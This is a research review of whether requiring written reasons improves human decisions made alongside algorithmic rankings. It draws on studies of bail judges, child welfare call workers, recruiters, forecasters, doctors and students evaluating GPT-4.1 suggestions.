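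Inspectors have more than violations to consider. When the city asked why they had departed from the list, they most often cited distance, but an algorithm's pick was often closer than the restaurant they went to next. Glaeser and colleagues also found little sign that inspectors favoured overdue inspections, more serious violations or more popular restaurants. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), concludes that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to serve other goals, but without improving outcomes.

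The inspectors may instead have relied on rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said inspectors associated violations with seafood restaurants, chains and older businesses, and the restaurants the inspectors prioritised were older on average than the algorithms' picks. An inspector required to give a written reason could have put "seafood restaurant" or "on my way", and either would have looked sensible.

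Nobody knows how clean the unvisited restaurants were. If inspectors skipped the algorithms' picks that they knew to be clean, the comparison makes the algorithms look better than they were. The picks they visited were not concentrated at the top of the algorithms' lists, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. The inspectors had ranked restaurants in the order they planned to visit them, which may not have been the order in which they expected to find violations. And a restaurant with many past violations may just have had a strict inspector.

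### Call workers and a faulty score

The contrary evidence that Green acknowledged came from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers on a child welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since 2016 a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, took advantage of a fault that the county discovered after the tool's launch. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes displayed a score that was too high or too low.

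The fault gave the researchers another way around the missing outcomes. They could recalculate the score the tool should have shown and check whether workers were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong. Although no one had told them about the fault, the workers did override wrong scores more often, and in particular they tended to catch cases where the displayed score understated the risk.

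Call workers could use what the caller told them as well as the family's administrative records, so they could notice when a score did not fit. The bail judges had less information and generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted under five minutes.

Fogliato and colleagues found a slight tendency towards automation bias in one group of cases, where the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or more. In these cases, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Having to justify overrides to a supervisor may have discouraged some correct ones, but workers may also have deferred because the score was high.

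The study compares workers' decisions with a corrected score, not with what later happened to the children. Overriding a wrong score counts as good if the worker did what the corrected score would have suggested, even if the corrected score was also a poor guide to that family. Many of the scoring errors were mild, so the study provides little evidence of how workers would handle a tool that made severe errors.

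Fogliato and colleagues describe an earlier study by Bushway and others as the closest to their own. It looked at sentencing in Maryland, where people had made mistakes in calculating the recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges became more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly low, but they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high.

### When people follow

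An employer that investigates only overrides will miss the errors recruiters make by following the ranking. Several studies suggest that recommendations sway people for reasons other than the quality of the advice. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, cite work showing that biased recommendations from language models can alter people's hiring decisions. They also cite a study by Dell'Acqua, which found that some recruiters "fall asleep at the wheel" when an AI assists them. In that study, experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better.

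Their own study examines gender balance at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, recruiters have first seen a list of 100 algorithm-recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each way of working, the researchers divided the chance of selection for a woman in the database by the chance for a man, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances.

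| How candidates were selected | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone, top of its list | 0.699 |
| Recruiter alone, list skipped | 0.813 |
| Recruiter who used the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| – contacts taken from the list | 0.791 |
| – contacts found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters who looked at the list chose a more balanced group of candidates from it than its top names, and the candidates they found afterwards were more balanced still. The ratio also rose from the CVs recruiters saw, to those they opened, to the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that more deliberate evaluation led to fairer choices, which is encouraging for a rule intended to make people deliberate.

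The comparison was not randomised, though. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the list, often based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed, so the two groups of vacancies may differ. The ratio also compares all the women and men in the database, qualified or not. It measures gender balance rather than the quality of the choice. Jobindex also does not know who got hired.

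In bail cases, recommendations can change judges' decisions without giving them new information about the defendant. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article for the same bank, reports that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for the judge, who can share the blame. This fits Barot's account of why accepting an algorithm's output feels safe.

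Public scrutiny can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges facing re-election. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards they returned to their usual behavior. Defendant misconduct barely changed. An election is a much blunter form of pressure than a supervisor reading a note, but the finding shows that people who expect to answer for a decision may defer more without choosing better.

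A persuasive explanation can also increase agreement. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran a field experiment in which 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 proposals for a global health competition. The task was innovation screening, but it resembled hiring in that evaluators decided which entries should go through to the next round. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail a proposal, and some also saw GPT-4's rationale for it.

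Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. On subjective criteria, evaluators who saw a rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. On objective criteria, which they could check against the facts, the rationale made no significant difference. Experts were as susceptible as other evaluators. Lane and colleagues stress that such rationales are plausible text and don't describe how the model reached its result.

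The proposals had no known right answers, so the extra agreement may have made decisions better or worse. But it came on the questions where evaluators had the least to check the AI against. In the mouse-tracking data, evaluators who clicked more on a recommendation to fail a proposal on objective grounds were more likely to override it, especially when they had a rationale to examine. They may have been checking the recommendation, or they may have already disagreed with it and been looking for support.

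Explanations can also prompt people to override for the wrong reasons. *When Should Humans Override AI?* (Gallaga) describes an experiment in which an AI read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants saw which words had influenced the prediction. Because they suspected bias, they were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it when those words were gendered, such as "he" or "she", than when they related to the job. These overrides were no more accurate than the others, even though "the AI relied on gender" would be a respectable reason to write down.

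### What separates the good overrides

Overriding led to worse decisions by most of the bail judges and, on average, by the hiring managers and restaurant inspectors. It led to better decisions by the Allegheny call workers and a minority of judges. A rule that only made overriding harder would have helped in some of these workplaces and done harm in others. The good overrides seem to be the ones that draw on private information, meaning facts that the person can see but the algorithm does not use.

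The best evidence comes from comparing bail judges with one another. Angelova and colleagues classed judges as low-skill if there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the algorithm, and classed the rest as high-skill. On average, low-skill judges raised misconduct by 3.5 percentage points relative to the algorithm, while high-skill judges lowered it by 1.5.

The two groups overrode at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for similar kinds of defendants. They also did not differ in experience, gender, race, political affiliation or whether they had a law degree. Only a past career in law enforcement distinguished them. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

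The researchers then built a model that predicted each group's decisions from only the information the algorithm used. If the judges had decided as the model predicted, the two groups would have done about equally well, both slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones and the low-skill judges' were worse, because of whatever else each group took into account.

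Much of that extra information was in the report that every judge received, which included facts the algorithm ignored, such as the defendant's address, the details of the charge and any warning signs a court officer had noted. Low-skill judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing than high-skill judges to release defendants with an officer's warning on file, even though those warnings did predict misconduct.

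Low-skill judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case. When a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. High-skill judges showed no detectable change. In a survey about setting money bail, low-skill judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

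Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The facts they could code from the reports, together with the algorithm's inputs, explain only about 1 of the 3.5 points by which the low-skill judges trailed the algorithm, and almost none of the high-skill judges' advantage. The researchers inferred the role of private information partly by ruling out other explanations.

A written reason can therefore cite a fact the software lacks and still not justify the override. A judge who wrote "lives out of state" and one who wrote "needs drug treatment" would both have cited something outside the score, but a reviewer would need to know which fact predicts misconduct to tell the good reason from the bad one. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which facts are predictive, for example by having them consider a defendant's finances when they set money bail.

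## Does having to write reasons improve judgement when no algorithm is involved?

The idea that writing reasons improves decisions is much older than ranking software, and most experiments on it involve no software. Researchers have tested it on judges, forecasters, doctors and purchasing officials. We can't infer from these experiments how a recruiter would treat a ranking, but they do help separate two possible effects of requiring reasons. People may think harder while they write, and they may be more careful because someone may read their reasons.

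### Writing before deciding

Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write" when they start to set out the argument for the ruling they have in mind, find that the argument doesn't hold, and change the ruling. Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, tested this effect on serving Chinese judges who were attending training courses.

In the main experiment, 145 judges read about a woman whose handbag three men had stolen from her car. She chased their motorcycle, hit it and killed one of them. The judges had to decide whether this was lawful or excessive self-defence and choose a sentence. Some also read that the money in the bag was a bribe she had solicited that day, for which she would face a separate trial. The bribe had no bearing on self-defence, so it should not have affected the sentence.

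Liu also varied what participants did just before the decision. One group went straight to the verdict, another first wrote down the legal and factual reasons that might support each of the two verdicts, and a third had to wait one minute.

The same judges decided a second case, which checked whether writing reasons just made them ignore details. A waiter whose employer owed him three months' pay stole about 23,000 yuan. Some judges also read that he had recently left prison after an earlier theft. Chinese law treats reoffending as a ground for a longer sentence, so judges were right to react to this fact. If writing just made them ignore details, the earlier conviction would lose its influence too.

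| Before the decision | Bribe mentioned | Bribe not mentioned | Gap | Earlier theft mentioned | Earlier theft not mentioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 | 4.25 | 3.20 | 1.05 |
| Writing reasons | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 4.32 | 3.32 | 1.00 |
| One-minute pause | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 4.17 | 3.33 | 0.84 |

*Average sentence in years.*

Judges who decided immediately gave the bribe-taker a sentence almost three times as long. Writing reasons cut that gap by about a year but did not change the effect of the earlier theft, which is the pattern a reasons requirement is supposed to produce.

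These results are less certain than they appear in the table. Each average in the self-defence case comes from only 20 to 27 judges, and the one-year reduction has a standard error of about half a year, so it is significant only at the 10% level. Conviction rates did not differ significantly. Judges who paused also did as well as those who wrote reasons. Those who wrote spent 322 seconds before deciding, those who paused spent 284 and those who did neither spent 206, so the benefit may have come from the extra time. If so, an employer could get much of it by making recruiters wait before they decide.

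Writing also made the judges less confident in the self-defence case, where average confidence was 72% among those who decided at once and 64% among those who wrote first. Confidence did not fall in the theft case. Liu's explanation is that the judges who wrote about the self-defence case had begun to doubt a misleading first reaction, and that they had no such reaction to the theft case.

An earlier experiment in the dissertation tested only the timing of written reasons. All the judges wrote reasons, some before deciding and some afterwards. In the case they considered, a poor man hit someone with his motorcycle while rushing his wife, who was in labour, to hospital. The law required him to pay full compensation, which he could hardly afford. Of the 37 judges who wrote first, 24 awarded the full amount, compared with 14 of the 44 who decided first. Those who decided first were also more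 confident (69% against 56%), and Liu suspects that they used the writing to convince themselves. People who have already made up their minds can usually find something to write. Liu and Li (2019) found in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify biased rulings.

The effect of timing is much clearer statistically than the effect on bias, but whether it was an improvement is debatable. Liu counts full compensation as the better decision because the law required it, but someone who thinks courts should have room for mercy could count it as the worse one. In *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) designed four preregistered experiments around cases like this, where a formal rule conflicts with what seems fair. They note that people expect written reasons to make judges keep more strictly to legal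 norms. Recruiters who must write their reasons first may likewise stick more closely to the official criteria, even when an exception would have been fair.

Who writes the reasons also seems to matter. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018), the published article on the self-defence research, added an experiment on delegating the writing, modelled on judges who leave their opinions to law clerks. Delegation reinforced bias. The experiment did not involve AI drafts, but the result is a bad sign for arrangements like Nevada's plan for AI-drafted benefit rulings.

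### When a few sentences change nothing

Larger experiments on the general public have had less hopeful results. Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, asked American adults to choose between policies. Some had to explain their attitude to the policy in a few sentences before choosing, some had to work through a simple cost-benefit calculation, some did both, and some did neither.

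In the experiment on party loyalty, 4,679 people considered a highway bill that the researchers attributed at random to Democrats or Republicans. When people followed no set procedure, support was about 30 percentage points higher if they thought the bill came from their own party. Writing reasons made almost no difference to this gap. The gap fell to about 19 points when people estimated what saving half an hour on a trip was worth to them, multiplied that by the number of trips, and subtracted the cost of the project.

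Another experiment tested framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded as lives saved or as deaths. Changing the wording shifted choices by 28 points. Writing reasons reduced the shift by about 4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect, and the calculation reduced it by about 10. By contrast, Liu cites a 1997 study by Sieck and Yates in which people who wrote out their thinking were less affected by framing.

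Writing reasons helped most with scope insensitivity, the tendency to ignore how large a benefit is. Without written reasons, people supported a crop insurance programme about equally whether it created 500 jobs or 2,500. With them, support was around 10 points higher for the larger programme, though this result too was borderline.

Different instructions may partly explain why writing helped Liu's judges with an irrelevant bribe but did not help Chen and Libgober's partisans. In the self-defence case, the judges had to write what could justify either verdict, while Chen and Libgober's participants only had to explain their own attitude. A loyal Democrat can explain why she likes a Democratic bill without thinking of anything new. In another study that Liu cites, car experts were less swayed by an arbitrary starting price when they had discussed reasons against it. But the studies also differ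 in the people and biases they tested, so this explanation remains a guess.

Chen and Libgober propose that a procedure fixes a bias only if it disrupts the mental process that produces it. They suggest that calculation works better than writing when the bias distorts how people weigh evidence. Under either explanation, the wording of the question matters. "Why did you invite number 40?" prompts people to defend their choice. Liu asked the judges something closer to "What are the arguments for number 40, and for number 10?"

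### Expecting a reader

Participants in these experiments did not have to defend their reasons to anyone, whereas employees usually do, or think they might. Psychologists call this expectation accountability. In the standard review of its effects, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that it makes people think more self-critically mainly when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if that person is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how people reached their conclusions.

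Under other conditions, accountability has no effect on judgement or makes it worse. Chen and Libgober quote the review's explanation of why it sometimes has no effect, which is that people pay more attention to their decision but "no new ways of solving the problem come into awareness". A recruiter who doesn't know which facts predict good work won't learn them by concentrating harder. Accountability can make a bias worse when the biased choice is easier to justify.

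Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe mixed findings on accountability in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter written for US intelligence agencies. In some experiments, accountable people took contrary evidence more seriously and gave better-calibrated probabilities, so that events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. In others, they became defensive, put more money into failing projects, or let uninformative details distract them. The last result is worrying for anyone choosing between people. The less skilled bail judges already gave too much weight to facts such as a missing telephone number, and having to write reasons could encourage more of this.

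An analyst who knows that the boss has strong opinions may just write a report that agrees with them. Tetlock and Mellers distinguish between accountability that changes what people say they think and accountability that changes how they think, and knowing the reader's views tends to produce the first kind. Staff at the Polish job centres believed that the ministry disliked corrections, so writing a reason for one is unlikely to have felt like an open inquiry.

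Expecting a remote reader may have no effect on judgement. Liu told some judges that students at Peking University would discuss their decisions and reasoning anonymously in a legal writing class. This made no detectable difference, though only 52 judges completed the experiment, and Liu thinks the anonymity may have made the pressure too weak. In an experiment by Stiglitz, a law professor at Cornell, people with money to share with a partner gave more if they had to explain themselves. The effect seemed strongest when they expected someone to review the explanation.

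Tetlock and Mellers also explain why accountability can alter decisions without improving them. They imagine three analysts who are equally good at telling which countries are secretly building nuclear weapons. One raises the alarm on faint evidence, and so misses few weapons programmes but accuses many innocent countries. Another waits for overwhelming evidence, and so accuses few innocent countries but misses many programmes. The third is in between. Pressure from above can easily turn one kind of analyst into another, but unless it also improves their information or how they use it, it only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Requiring written reasons has the same effect if it only makes recruiters override the algorithm less often.

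### Judged on the process or on the result

People under *process accountability* expect to justify how they reached a decision, while those under *outcome accountability* expect to be judged by how it turned out. Requiring written reasons is a form of process accountability, because the reader sees the reasoning long before anyone knows the result.

For years most researchers favoured holding people accountable for their process rather than their outcomes. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found in 1996 that outcome accountability harmed judgement in laboratory tasks where people judged the attitudes of others. They compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure but no advice on how to do it. In 2002, Brtek and Motowidlo studied interview validity, which is how well interviewers' ratings predict job performance. Validity rose when interviewers expected to justify their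 procedure and fell when they expected to answer for their accuracy. Outcome accountability also made interviewers less attentive, which seems to be part of the reason.

The advantage of process accountability depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) compared the two kinds of accountability in three studies where people judged cases from several pieces of information. In the simpler tasks, each piece added to or subtracted from the answer regardless of the others. Hiring would be like this if every year of experience made a candidate slightly better, whatever else was on the CV. In the complex tasks, the meaning of one fact depended on another. For instance, frequent job changes may be a bad sign in a candidate with weak references but a good sign in one who was promoted each time.

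Process accountability (having to justify how a judgement was made) consistently led to better judgements than outcome accountability in the simple tasks, but not in the complex ones. People can judge a case by deciding how much each fact counts and adding up the total, or by comparing the case with similar ones they remember. Process accountability improved people's use of the first method but did not change their use of the second, and the first method gives wrong answers when the facts interact. The effects also varied with people's analytical intelligence and thinking style.

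This complicates the case for requiring written reasons alongside a ranking. A simple scoring formula already adds up separate facts well. A recruiter is more likely to improve on the formula by noticing an unusual combination of facts, and justifying the process helped least with that kind of judgement. This inference goes beyond what de Langhe and colleagues tested, but *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) makes the related point that the more precisely an organisation can describe a good process, the more easily it can hand the job to an algorithm.

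Chang and colleagues also challenged the preference for process more directly, with an experiment that lasted ten months instead of an hour. About 1,850 volunteers forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. They could answer up to 137 questions, revise their forecasts and add written justifications. The researchers gave them all the same training in forecasting methods, then randomly assigned them to one of three forms of accountability. The outcome group was scored on accuracy, the process group on method, and the hybrid group on both, equally weighted.

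Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as revising forecasts often and linking to sources. The rest came from other forecasters' ratings of how useful the written justifications were.

The accuracy measure was the Brier score, where lower is better. For a question with two possible answers it is

(probability given to the right answer − 1)² + (probability given to the wrong answer − 0)²

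Giving 75% to the correct answer would score 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125, while always saying 50% would score 0.5.

When forecasts were averaged within each group, the outcome accountability group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33, with lower scores being better. The outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the tournament. Among individual forecasters, the difference was small, and on one of the two accuracy measures it was not significant overall. Chang and colleagues think the process group stuck to recommended practice while the outcome group was freer to learn from its results. In a separate comparison, forecasters held accountable for outcomes scored 0.28 and those not held accountable scored 0.41, but the researchers caution that the two groups were not well matched.

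Process accountability did make explanations more persuasive. When other forecasters read a justification from the process group, who expected to be graded on their reasoning, they revised their own forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. But the average revision improved accuracy by about the same amount whichever group had written the justification. A manager who reads reason records therefore can't assume that a convincing one reflects a good decision.

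The forecasters had an advantage over recruiters because every question had a clear answer, which they soon learned. When a recruiter rejects someone, it may only be possible to judge how the recruiter made the decision.

### Justifications at work

The best-known workplace trial concerned antibiotic prescribing. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and similar infections, where they don't help. In 2016 Meeker and colleagues reported a randomised trial of several ways to discourage this, run over 18 months in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. One method was a prompt that asked for a written justification when a doctor ordered an antibiotic for such an infection. The prompt disappeared if the doctor cancelled the order. Otherwise, the justification went into the patient's record, where colleagues could see it. If the doctor left the box empty, the record showed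 that no justification had been given.

Inappropriate prescribing fell from about 23% of visits to 5% in practices with the prompt, and from about 24% to 13% in the comparison practices. The prompt therefore accounts for roughly 7 of the 18 percentage points, which is still a large effect for a single text box.

In a follow-up covering the year after the prompts stopped, prescribing rose from about 6% to 10% in the practices that had used them and fell from about 14% to 12% in the comparison practices. If writing justifications had taught the doctors something lasting, their prescribing should have stayed low. It seems more likely that the prompts worked while they were present, either as a reminder or as a nuisance that doctors could avoid by not prescribing.

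The trial is encouraging evidence for requiring reasons for only one of the options. But guidelines had already established that antibiotics were wrong for these patients, so a prompt that merely discouraged prescribing would push doctors towards the right answer. With a ranking, nobody knows in advance whether following or overriding it is the mistake.

Stiglitz (2025), in *Empty Reasons?*, studied something close to a natural experiment in a US programme that reserves some federal contracts for small businesses with disadvantaged owners. Officials could award many of these contracts to a chosen firm without competition or explanation. From March 2011, they had to justify doing so if the contract was worth more than $20 million. The justification had to state what the agency needed, cite the legal exemption, and find that the price was fair and that skipping competition was in the government's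 interest. A designated official had to approve the justification, and the agency had to publish it. The legal test for when officials could skip competition did not change.

Smaller contracts needed no justification, so they show what would probably have happened anyway:

effect of the requirement = change in competition for contracts above $20 million − change in competition for smaller contracts

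The requirement substantially increased competition. Stiglitz's 2021 draft of *Empty Reasons?* estimated that it reduced uncompetitive awards by 35 to 50 percentage points. The upper estimate came from comparing contracts just above and just below the $20 million line. The published article reports that sophisticated parties had arranged to keep contracts under the line, which is a reason to distrust that estimate. The lower estimate does not depend on the comparison, but those contracts could distort it too.

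The rule also had drawbacks. Officials awarded fewer large contracts under the programme, fewer went to firms with tribal owners, and more went to firms around Washington. Stiglitz suggests that the rule favoured firms with access to lawyers who knew how to produce a justification. The rule increased competition, as Congress wanted, but the programme also exists to help disadvantaged businesses. The study also cannot separate the effect of thinking from the effect of avoiding hassle, because officials could escape the writing, the approval and the publicity by opening the contract to bids.

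Pay decisions are closer to hiring because they involve judging people. Castilla followed almost 9,000 employees of a large private company before and after it made managers accountable for how they distributed performance-related rewards and made the process more transparent. Before the change, women, ethnic minorities and employees born outside the United States received smaller rewards than white American-born men with the same performance ratings, job and manager. The gap shrank afterwards. The 2015 study had no comparison company, and the firm introduced its new procedures together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from having to justify decisions. Still, the study suggests that answering for decisions about people can reduce unequal treatment in a real firm.

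### Choices that are hard to put into words

Some decisions get worse when people analyse them. In 1991 Wilson and Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who just tasted the jams correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The usual explanation is that people choose reasons that are easy to put into words, such as a jam being lumpy, and then adjust their opinion to fit those reasons.

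Liu cites McMackin and Slovic's related finding that deliberation can harm decisions about aesthetic matters, but considers the danger irrelevant to judges because deciding a case is mostly analytical. Hiring is harder to classify because comparing qualifications is analytical, but forming an impression of how someone would lead a team is closer to judging the taste of jam. The Dutch regulator's example of the assessor and the leadership score describes the same risk.

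The harm from discouraging reliance on such impressions depends on how good they were. A rule that deterred the hiring managers studied by Hoffman and colleagues from making a few exceptions might have done little harm. But some of what the most skilled bail judges noticed may have been hard to write down, and a rule that accepted only clear reasons could have reduced their advantage over the algorithm.

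Writing reasons seems to improve judgement most when people write before they commit to a view, don't know what the reader wants to hear, and can put the relevant facts into words. The first two conditions often don't hold for a recruiter with a ranked list. The recruiter sees the scores before reading any CVs, and an employer that paid for the software has made it fairly clear that it favours following the ranking.

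## Do written reasons help people tell good algorithmic advice from bad?

Few experiments have required people to write reasons while using advice from software. The clearest evidence that this helps comes from a university class, where students who had to justify their choices accepted far fewer bad suggestions from a language model. Results from experiments with forecasters and auditors are less encouraging or harder to interpret. In the one experiment on choosing job applicants, telling people they would have to explain their choices made no detectable difference. None of these experiments involved decisions about real applicants or claimants.

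### Students who had to justify every choice

Tao and colleagues ran their experiment in a data science course at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using data to settle a debate about teaching methods. GPT-4.1, an inexpensive language model from OpenAI, then suggested eight revisions to each proposal.

Four suggestions were designed to be sound and four to be flawed. Of the flawed ones, one cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended an irrelevant data source, one misinterpreted what the results would mean, and one would have hidden the hypothesis among background information. The lead author checked a sample of 152 suggestions and found that 147 were as intended.

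Every student saw all eight suggestions at once, with a note that AI content can include mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion. Another 64 had to do the same and write a brief reason for each acceptance or rejection.

| | Choice only | Choice with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
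| Gap between the two | 16 points | 45 points |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

On average, students who wrote reasons accepted about 1.6 of the four flawed suggestions, compared with 2.6 for those who did not. Acceptance fell for each of the four flaws. The difference for sound suggestions was not statistically significant, so it is safest to assume that writing left their acceptance unchanged. The gap between acceptance of sound and flawed suggestions therefore widened, as it would if writing made students more selective. If writing had only made them more reluctant to accept advice, they would have rejected more of the sound suggestions too.

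The written reasons were much less impressive. Students who accepted flawed suggestions mostly wrote vague approval, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others relied on a general rule, such as that extra evidence is always good, without asking whether this evidence suited their proposal. Some repeated the AI's claim that a change would improve the flow. Many students who rejected suggestions simply called the change unnecessary, and some wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion.

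Students who correctly rejected the invented theory often missed its flaw. Only 14 of them mentioned that it might be false. The most common objection, from 24 students, was that the theory contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of those students gave no other reason. A student who thinks this way would also reject a genuine theory that challenged her argument. The experiment counts her decision as correct, but a supervisor who read her reason would have grounds to worry about her next decision.

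Some of the students who spotted the invention looked up the source, and others already knew enough about theories of learning to be suspicious. Tao and colleagues conclude that asking for reasons lets people apply what they know but does little to fill gaps in their knowledge, so it may mostly help those who are already well prepared. They couldn't test this because the activity was anonymous and they had no measure of what each student knew beforehand. The less skilled bail judges seem to have had a similar problem with the information the algorithm ignored.

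The students were anonymous and ungraded, so fear of a critical reader is unlikely to explain much of the improvement. Tao and colleagues think grading might have produced a larger effect, because students would have put more effort into their reasons. The researchers did not check whether the revised proposals were any better.

### How much the gain depends on the advice

Half the suggestions were flawed, which is far more than students would normally get from a current model. Tao and colleagues therefore warn against reading the acceptance rates as estimates of everyday behaviour. The rates are still useful for a hypothetical calculation of what written reasons would be worth with better advice. The share of correct choices is

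(share of advice that is sound × acceptance rate for sound advice) + (share that is flawed × rejection rate for flawed advice)

With half the advice flawed, students who chose without writing reasons were right in 58% of cases overall (81% when the advice was sound and 35% when it was flawed). Students who wrote reasons were right in 72.5% of cases overall (86% when the advice was sound and 59% when it was flawed).

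If only a tenth of the advice were flawed, the students who only chose would be right in 76.4% of cases (0.9 × 81% + 0.1 × 35%), and those who wrote reasons in 78.8% (0.9 × 81% + 0.1 × 59%). Both calculations use 81% for sound advice, on the assumption that the five-point difference between the groups was due to chance.

| Share of advice that is flawed | Choice only | With written reasons | Accepting everything |
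|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 58.0% | 72.5% | 50% |
| A tenth | 76.4% | 78.8% | 90% |

The gain shrinks from 14.5 percentage points to 2.4. If the difference for sound advice were real, the second figure in the bottom row would be 83.3%, but accepting all the advice would still produce better results because the students rejected too much sound advice. If a tenth of the advice were flawed, only about 26% of the rejections by students who wrote reasons would be right, and more than half would have to be right for these students to improve on the software.

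With a tenth of the advice flawed, the 2.4-point gain would also disappear if writing reasons lowered acceptance of sound advice from 81% to about 78%. The experiment was too small to rule this out, because the confidence interval for the change in acceptance of sound advice includes a fall of four or five points as well as a substantial rise.

The comparison with accepting everything slightly understates how well the students did, because the formula counts every rejection of a sound suggestion as a mistake, even though writers may not want every sound suggestion about their work. People might also check suggestions less, or trust them more, if bad ones were rare. Even so, an employer with a fairly accurate ranking should expect a much smaller improvement than it might hope for from the 24-point drop in the acceptance of flawed suggestions.

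### Did writing make people think?

Writing a reason might improve decisions by making people think about the merits. It might also work as friction, extra effort that makes one option less attractive or slows people down. An employer that only wants fewer errors may not care which explanation is right. But if friction is responsible, a simpler obstacle would work as well as a text box, and the same obstacle could do harm in a workplace where people make the opposite mistake.

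An older experiment with forecasters, Goodwin's *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000), provides strong support for friction. A statistical forecast that extends a regular pattern can miss a special event that people know is coming, such as a shop's promotion next month. People can improve the forecast by adjusting it for the event. But earlier research had found that they also made needless changes to reliable forecasts and ignored forecasts that would have been an ideal starting point.

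Goodwin tested three remedies. One kept the statistical forecast as the default unless the person explicitly asked to change it. Another required the person to record a reason for any change. The third had people enter an adjustment to the forecast instead of a new figure.

Forecasters used the statistical forecasts better and got more accurate results when they had to record a reason for changing them. Having to request the change without giving a reason also helped, so the explanation may not be what made the difference. The third remedy was less successful. Both successful remedies made changing a forecast slightly more trouble than leaving it alone, which may have discouraged the needless changes forecasters were known to make. The antibiotic prompt could have worked in the same way.

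That explanation fits the students less well. They had to write a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so neither choice let them avoid the work. Extra clicks don't seem to have mattered much either. Another 62 students answered a single question about the whole batch, as they would with most commercial AI tools, and 32% of them accepted everything, compared with 31% of students who had to decide on each suggestion separately but didn't have to give reasons.

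Tao and colleagues therefore argue that writing reasons made the difference rather than the additional steps, though they admit that their design can't fully separate the effect of writing from that of the time and effort it takes. Being asked for reasons may also have made students suspect that something was wrong with the suggestions. But that suspicion alone should have made them warier of all suggestions, and they accepted as many sound ones as before.

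The time students took is a more serious rival explanation. Without written reasons, students who accepted every suggestion spent a median of 53 seconds on their decisions, and the rest spent about two minutes. With written reasons, the medians were about two minutes and five minutes. Some of the extra time must have gone on typing, but students may have used the rest to reread the suggestions. Liu's judges did as well after a minute's pause as after writing reasons. To test this, Tao and colleagues suggest adding a group that has to write something equally long that doesn't evaluate the advice.

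A student who accepted all eight suggestions and wrote a reason for each took about as long as a more selective student who wrote no reasons, so spending more time did not necessarily mean scrutinizing the suggestions more closely.

### Auditors with a decision aid

Experiments on auditors suggest that a decision aid can cancel the benefit of having to justify a judgment. In a 1990 study by Ashton, auditors predicted companies' bond ratings, which grade how likely a company is to repay its debts. Having to justify their predictions improved the auditors' performance when they worked without an aid, but not when they had one.

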